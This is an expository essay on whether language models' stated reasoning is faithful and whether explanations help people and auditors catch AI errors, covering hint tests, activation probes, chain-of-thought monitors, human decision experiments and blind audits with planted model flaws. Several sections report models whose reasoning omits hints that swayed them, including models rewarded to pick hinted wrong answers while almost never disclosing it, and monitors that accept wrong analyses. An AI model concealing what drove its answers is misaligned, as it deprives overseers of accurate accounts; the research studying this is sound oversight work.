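Steerling-8B is one of the few language models with explanations built into their arithmetic. For most others, the closest thing to an explanation is the model's stated reasoning. Many researchers treat it as one, and it looks like one because it is written in ordinary sentences that precede the answer and usually lead up to it. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used stated reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

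Text that comes before an answer did not necessarily cause it. A model produces each word by passing numbers through many layers, and the words need not describe those numbers. Suppose a loan officer asks a model to review an application and adds, "I expect we'll have to refuse this one." The model writes three sentences about the applicant's short credit history and recommends refusal. It could have written the same text whether the recommendation came from the credit history or from the officer's remark. In the second case, the model would have written about whatever weakness the application contained.

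### The hint test

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. They first ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers A, they drop the case. If it switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

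Suppose researchers ask a model 400 questions, and 100 of its answers change when a hint is added. The reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those 100 cases, so the disclosure rate is 30 per cent. The rate leaves out the other 300 questions, so it does not mean that 70 per cent of the model's reasoning is false. Some of the changes may also be accidental, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If 10 of the 100 answers would have changed the same way without the hint, and their reasoning does not mention it, the rate among the changes the hint caused is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent.

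### Results from 2023 to 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 by biasing prompts towards wrong answers, for instance by suggesting one. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, while the models' explanations gave other reasons for the answers.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer as it did with its full reasoning, the missing sentences had probably not determined that answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems.

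The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population owned a television, and 24 per cent of those people owned at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The written steps clearly affected that answer, but this does not prove that they included everything that affected it.

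Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to inspect the computation, so they could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that any text was faithful.

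Developers then began training "reasoning models" to write at length before answering. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, marked the suggested answers with a black square. The reasoning models they tested mentioned the square in 17 to 35 per cent of the answers it changed, compared with 3 per cent for the best model of the older type.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic reported that when models used a hint to answer a question, their reasoning disclosed it on average 25 per cent of the time for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems increased disclosure at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and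 20 per cent on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

### What the reasoning mentions and the answer leaves out

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered more than the model's size, which hardly predicted the rate. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access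 to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those that falsely told the model it had previously chosen the hinted answer.

These higher rates are not good evidence that stated reasoning became more faithful after 2025. R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference could come from more explicit hints, changes to the model, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement.

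In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is the only part some products show. Young took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched them for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions hint | Answer omits hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

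In about two-thirds of these cases, the answer gave no sign of the hint, though many answers were just a single letter, with no explanation at all. A more serious problem is an answer that gives a false reason. One hint pointed R1 to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral crusts on urinary catheters. R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. Its answer then gave an argument found nowhere in the reasoning, that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which contains fewer minerals to form crusts.

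The search may overstate the gap. Its keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are likely to appear in thousands of words of reasoning even when the model isn't discussing the hint. Young also notes that the search misses paraphrases in both the reasoning and the answer.

### Answers settled before the text reaches them

In hint tests, researchers infer what happens inside a model from its outputs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. Throughout the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when they cut its reasoning off. They also had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated a final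 answer.

On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before it was clear from the text. In 215 of 522 responses from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. On a question about what "New World Order" had meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer never changed.

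On graduate-level science questions, however, all three predictions for R1 started near chance and improved together, as one would expect if the written steps were helping to produce the answer. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions, but less strongly.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without disclosing an answer the model has already settled on. The term may be too strong for some cases, because a student who is fairly sure of an answer may still sensibly check the alternatives. But the checking rarely helped on the exam questions. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent cut token use by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the original performance. Some passages seemed to reflect real uncertainty, as backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were more than twice as frequent in responses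 where the probe was not confident throughout.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as newer models stop changing their answers in response to hints. In Young's study, hints still changed 20 to 45 per cent of answers on average, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues propose a test without hints, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

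They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

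If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 85 per cent with them, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25 per cent.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11 to 37 per cent. The conclusion held when the predictors read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. Scores averaged 43 per cent on diabetes and 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Between 5 and 15 per cent of each model's explanations misled every predictor.

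When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The unrelated model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so much of the benefit did not depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. The remaining difference appeared in all five families of models, which is reasonable evidence that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that another model's explanation does not.

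### Doubts about the measurements

Disclosure rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared different classifiers on the same responses. One pipeline accepted any text containing certain phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter standard, accepting a text only if its reasoning relied on the hint rather than just mentioning it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline but seventh under Sonnet. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the pipeline accepted 883 texts that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected.

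Stated reasoning may also omit a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, because a few sentences cannot fully describe a computation spread across a whole network. They trained models to forget individual steps of reasoning that had failed the hint test. For one small Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could examine, so the stated reasoning in those cases had contained something that mattered to the answer.

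Their other main result is less persuasive. When they sampled 16 responses to each question, a Gemma model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in close to 90 per cent of cases. But if each response independently had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89 per cent of the time, and a user normally sees only one response. For hints in metadata or marked by black squares, sampling more responses made little difference.

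Researchers could settle some of these disputes by scoring the tests on texts whose faithfulness is already known. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares the tests' results with labels from expert annotators. The table gives Cohen's kappa for one set of logic questions, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
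|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a mistake | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Rewording the reasoning | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Removing steps | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

Even the best result, 0.30, is weak agreement. The same test matched the experts' labels 83 per cent of the time, but a test can achieve high accuracy by usually giving the more common label.

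The known answers used as labels are also tied to particular tasks. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have obtained them either from experts or from tasks constructed so that the outputs reveal which intermediate computations must have occurred. A test that works on these tasks may fail on others. Training a model to score well on one measure of faithfulness may also not improve its score on another. A single disclosure rate in a system card is therefore weak grounds for trusting a model's reasoning, or for choosing one model over another.

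### Visible, faithful and useful reasoning

An overseer may care less about whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful than about whether it helps to catch bad answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that these two properties need different evidence, and that readable reasoning doesn't establish either.

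| Claim about the reasoning | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It is visible | An observer has access to the text | The developer hides or summarises it |
| It is faithful | Measurements of the model's activations, and experiments that change them | The text is incomplete, or rationalises an answer already settled |
| It is useful for detecting a behaviour | A particular monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases | The monitor cannot judge what it reads |

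In one experiment, a DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, then removed the variation along that direction. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about flaws was connected to the computation behind its verdict.

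A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses. Although it had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, the jury gave the right grade only 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 53 per cent it would have achieved by grading every analysis "correct". In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The program's functions all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen that way, but the jury unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human graders agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them.

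In all 22 test cases of another experiment, a monitor that read the model's reasoning correctly identified whether a false appeal to authority had changed the model's answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning had added nothing measurable. The leading developers now compare monitors with and without access to the reasoning, which guards against mistaking a monitor's success for evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the behaviour failed.

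Li and colleagues do not claim to have proved that faithfulness and usefulness are fully independent, and the activation experiment is too weak to show that the security reasoning as a whole was faithful. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on such a proof, uses the example of a university checking whether a tutoring assistant defers to false claims of authority. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but should not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. A stronger monitor might catch more errors, but that would not show that the reasoning was faithful.

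### When a model has to write its steps down

A model's stated reasoning can reveal a lot about its computation even when it is unfaithful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the text as a scratchpad that a model needs for some tasks but not for others. The researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decipher. One defined the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin filler text, for a total of 4,056. A model that cannot decipher such a clue internally has to write down at least some of the steps.

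METR collected 21,272 responses involving clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning. Only three plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. The hint test is stricter because it requires a mention of the clue, and by that standard the models were unreliable even with complex clues.

The researchers then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, each problem and the solver's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the responses that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did almost as well when the clue was simple and the reasoning never mentioned it, presumably because a right answer without a real solution looks suspicious.

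Those rates could still produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag almost 3,800 responses that did not use one, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues consistently. METR acknowledges that this may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

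METR expects many dangerous behaviours, such as planning sabotage, to be complex enough that models would benefit from writing their steps down. The loan officer's remark is a much simpler influence. A model can tell that the officer expects a refusal without writing anything down, so the remark could change its recommendation and leave no sign in the text. The applicant would then receive reasons about their credit history that might be accurate but had little to do with the refusal.

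## Experiments with people: do explanations help them catch a system's errors

Whether or not an explanation is faithful, it might help a loan officer spot a bad recommendation. Researchers test this by giving people cases with known answers and counting how many they get right. Some participants work alone, some see the AI's prediction, and some see the prediction with an explanation.

Comparing people who see a system's predictions and explanations with people who work without the system measures the combined effect of both. To measure the effect of the explanations alone, researchers have to compare people who see both with people who see only the predictions.

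Two studies of medical specialists show why the effect of explanations should be measured separately from the effect of predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent when they received AI predictions, and explanations produced no significant further gain. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its explained AI raised accuracy by six points, although 5.2 of those points came from the prediction and the other 0.8 could be chance.

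### How much explanations add on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag left out experiments like the one with the neurosurgeons, in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice under one condition can affect performance under the next.

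The studies used different tasks, so Haag expressed each difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. People scored 0.52 standard deviations higher using AI with explanations than with no support, but only 0.09 higher than with AI alone (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16).

A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is very small in practice. In one recent experiment on used-car prices, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so a difference of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in every hundred. The gain over no support would be about six in every hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54 per cent of people with predictions alone, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

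Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had documented how they assigned people to groups and whether they had excluded participants afterwards. The gain over AI alone was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

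Changing the type of explanation did not clearly help. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance.

An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations rarely affect decisions, or that they help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong. The second possibility would matter a great deal to anyone relying on people to catch mistakes. To tell these apart, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

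### A biased model in the hospital

The clearest test of this kind is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

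Each clinician then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the team had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray.

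| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

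The heat maps did highlight irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the tests with planted cues, heat maps often failed to separate faulty models from sound ones. Here they gave clinicians a real clue, yet most of the harm from the biased models remained. According to Jabbour, this is because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone still has to work out that the model is using age as a shortcut. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

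### Following advice more often without judging it better

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them recognise an AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that leads people to follow it more often will make more of their decisions correct.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices in online used-car listings were reasonable or too high. A language model gave advice that was right for exactly 75 per cent of the listings. Some participants also received a written explanation, and some saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone.

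| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance, by 2.1 points without the separate verdicts and by 3.8 points with them. But they did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. With explanations, people followed right advice more often but rejected wrong advice about as often as without them, or slightly less. Even the most successful group scored below the 75 per cent it would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

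With the fullest display, participants were about ten percentage points more likely to follow right advice than with the simplest, but about eight points less likely to reject wrong advice. If people behaved the same way with a worse model, the fullest display would reduce their accuracy once the model was right less than about 47 per cent of the time. A model that does well overall could be that inaccurate for a particular group, such as elderly patients.

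When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement was a bad reason to trust the advice, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the advice was no more reliable when the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them did not change how often people caught errors.

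Fluent writing can also increase reliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions, alone or with explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions.

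Participants followed the AI significantly more often when they read neutral explanations than when they saw only its predictions. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and the most extreme ones seemed to put some people off. Reliance increased at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the full text appeared. The team expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the explanations did not help than that they did harm.

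In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by showing them one after the other. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. Each time, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

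| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but did not improve their answers. Their answers improved because of the prediction, which did not make them more confident. Practitioners' reports that explanation tools helped them could also partly reflect greater confidence without better answers.

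The experiment with 27 people could have missed a small benefit, but a second experiment on similar puzzles gave a similar result. Its 100 participants answered correctly 24.6 per cent of the time when working alone and 53.5 to 60.5 per cent with AI. Adding written explanations, heat maps or the model's probabilities for each answer made no significant difference. People who read explanations by a language model corrected only 16.2 per cent of its mistakes.

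Explanations may make people less careful by increasing their trust in a system. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, gave about half of them SHAP explanations, and counted how often participants abandoned a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong advice. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But these people also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with making the mistake more often.

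These opposing effects could help explain why the average benefit in other experiments is so small, but the evidence for them is indirect. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so they cannot be sure that these attitudes caused the mistakes.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Some explanations help people catch errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer without any work, or make the effort to do the task alone or use the explanation to check the answer.

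Suppose, as a simplification, that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a right answer is worth b, and checking takes effort worth c but always leads to the right answer. Accepting every answer earns 0.8b on average, while checking earns b − c, so checking is worthwhile only if c is less than 0.2b. If a right answer pays 50 cents, that limit is ten cents' worth of effort. If it pays one cent, the limit is 0.2 cents, which almost any effort would exceed.

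On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easy enough to check. Many explanations don't do this. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing an estimate for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much work as making a new estimate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four possible exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

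Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and took much more work to solve unaided. It did not measurably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than a prediction alone, because people had to trace each step themselves. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents for each right answer instead of one cent also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

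Mazes are an unusually favourable case for using explanations to catch errors, since anyone can see that a route crosses a wall. Loan decisions have no such visible check, so an officer who learns that low income lowered an applicant's score by 0.25 still does not know whether the applicant would repay.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this purpose. On this account, a chatbot's link to the relevant regulation would be useful.

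Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together did better than either did alone. The combination did better in all five tests where the explanation allowed verification. It failed to do so in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did well enough with the AI's recommendations and confidence scores that the explanations may have added nothing. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already public, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new results.

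A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues offers some newer support. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that 60 per cent of the AI's answers were right.

| Help provided | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
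| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Unlike the used-car buyers, people who read the AI's explanations in this experiment got better at both following its right answers and correcting its wrong ones, and they were the only group to do better than the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's account, since a reader can check a logical argument against the question. But explanations by experts, which readers could check in the same way, helped much less. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

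### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging recent result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists wrote down diagnoses for 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI. Others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

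Radiologists who read an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. Those who received a ranked list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

The explanation may not account for all of the 7.2 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, raising its accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. When the researchers kept only the cases where all versions of the advice were equally correct or equally incorrect, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this restriction also removed many cases where the advice could have made a difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

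Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list: radiologists accepted 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, but accepted the list's first diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. However, radiologists who received a bare diagnosis accepted only 25 to 31 per cent of wrong ones, so the reasoning did not noticeably improve on giving no explanation. Much of its advantage over the bare diagnosis therefore seems to have come from better advice and from greater willingness to accept correct advice.

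### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments were brief. Participants spent a median of 17 minutes on the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues and never learned whether their decisions were right. The experiments cannot show whether a loan officer who uses the same system for years is more likely to discover where it tends to fail or to stop reading the explanations.

Many participants were members of the public recruited online, although the hospital trial suggests that professional training is not enough to make explanations work. Several studies used language models that developers have since replaced. If newer models make fewer mistakes, following their advice more often will raise average accuracy further, even if people get no better at catching the remaining mistakes.

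Accuracy measures only part of what an explanation can do. Haag notes that it leaves out the time and mental effort a decision takes, and what people learn from explanations over time. Accuracy in these experiments also leaves out accountability, because the participants were making decisions rather than contesting decisions made about them. For example, an applicant can spot a wrong income figure that a loan officer may be unable to check quickly.

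## Blind audits: what inspectors find with different levels of access

An auditor has to judge a whole model, rather than one applicant at a time as a loan officer does. To measure how well auditors do this, researchers plant a flaw in a model, give the model to human or automated auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and check whether their findings match it. Varying what the auditors may examine shows how much each kind of access helps. The tests with planted cues in X-rays were similar, but they scored the explanation itself. A blind audit scores only the auditor's conclusion, so a correct explanation earns no credit if the auditor misreads it.

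A good test also includes models without planted flaws. Otherwise, an auditor could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. The table applies its main distinctions to the invented bank and adds a row for explanations.

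| Access | What the auditor can examine | What an auditor of the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Submit altered applications and compare the scores |
| Queries with explanations | The same, plus reasons or feature scores | Start with the inputs that the explanations name |
| Weights and activations | The model's internals, with permission to retrain a copy | Check whether the model internally represents an applicant's sex |
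| Development records | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Discover that the training data included few young borrowers |

An auditor may have the development records but not the weights, or the reverse. In intermediate arrangements, the developer reveals only some internal values.

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors must guess which ones matter and can miss a flaw that only a rare input triggers. They cannot study parts of a system separately, for instance to find out whether the model or a filter blocked a harmful answer. A model may pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, especially if the developer knows the test and adjusts the outputs. Explanations computed from queries are often unreliable. When auditors find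 a failure through queries, they learn little about how to fix it.

Queries also cannot rule out a flaw without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics. Even after a thousand even-handed answers, the next could be slanted. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the model's activations. If the classifier could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring, because the model would seem to lack the information it needs to do it.

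In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms professionally, rejects these objections. Mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, such as black patients, and leave the cause to engineers. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. This argument is persuasive for audits of discrimination. But mathbabe has considerably more than query access, because companies supply all the historical data they can on how their systems treated real people. Such data also cannot show how a model would treat people who have not applied yet, like the joint applicants in the earlier example.

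*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating query access as the minimum for an informative audit. One advantage of query access is that the results faithfully represent how the system behaves, while a post-hoc explanation may not.

### Planted flaws in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested what an auditor can achieve with queries alone. They trained eight models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network, on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, giving 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

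The models' outputs were log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a 50 per cent risk into about 27 per cent. Each flawed copy had one of three faults:

- It lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup defined by two or three conditions, such as being over 75 and having a particular symptom. The subgroups contained 6 to 13 per cent of patients.
- It reversed a known risk factor. If f(x) is the clean model's output for a patient and f(x₀) is its output for the same patient without the factor, the flawed copy returned f(x) − 2(f(x) − f(x₀)). A symptom that should have added 1.2 therefore subtracted 1.2.
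- It added a sudden jump of 1, up or down, above some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and obtain predictions for any patients it invented. It audited each model three times, and an audit typically took 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent) and nearly always listed it first. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent is based on 24 models rather than 72 independent runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

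A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment does not show how well it would find an unexpected kind.

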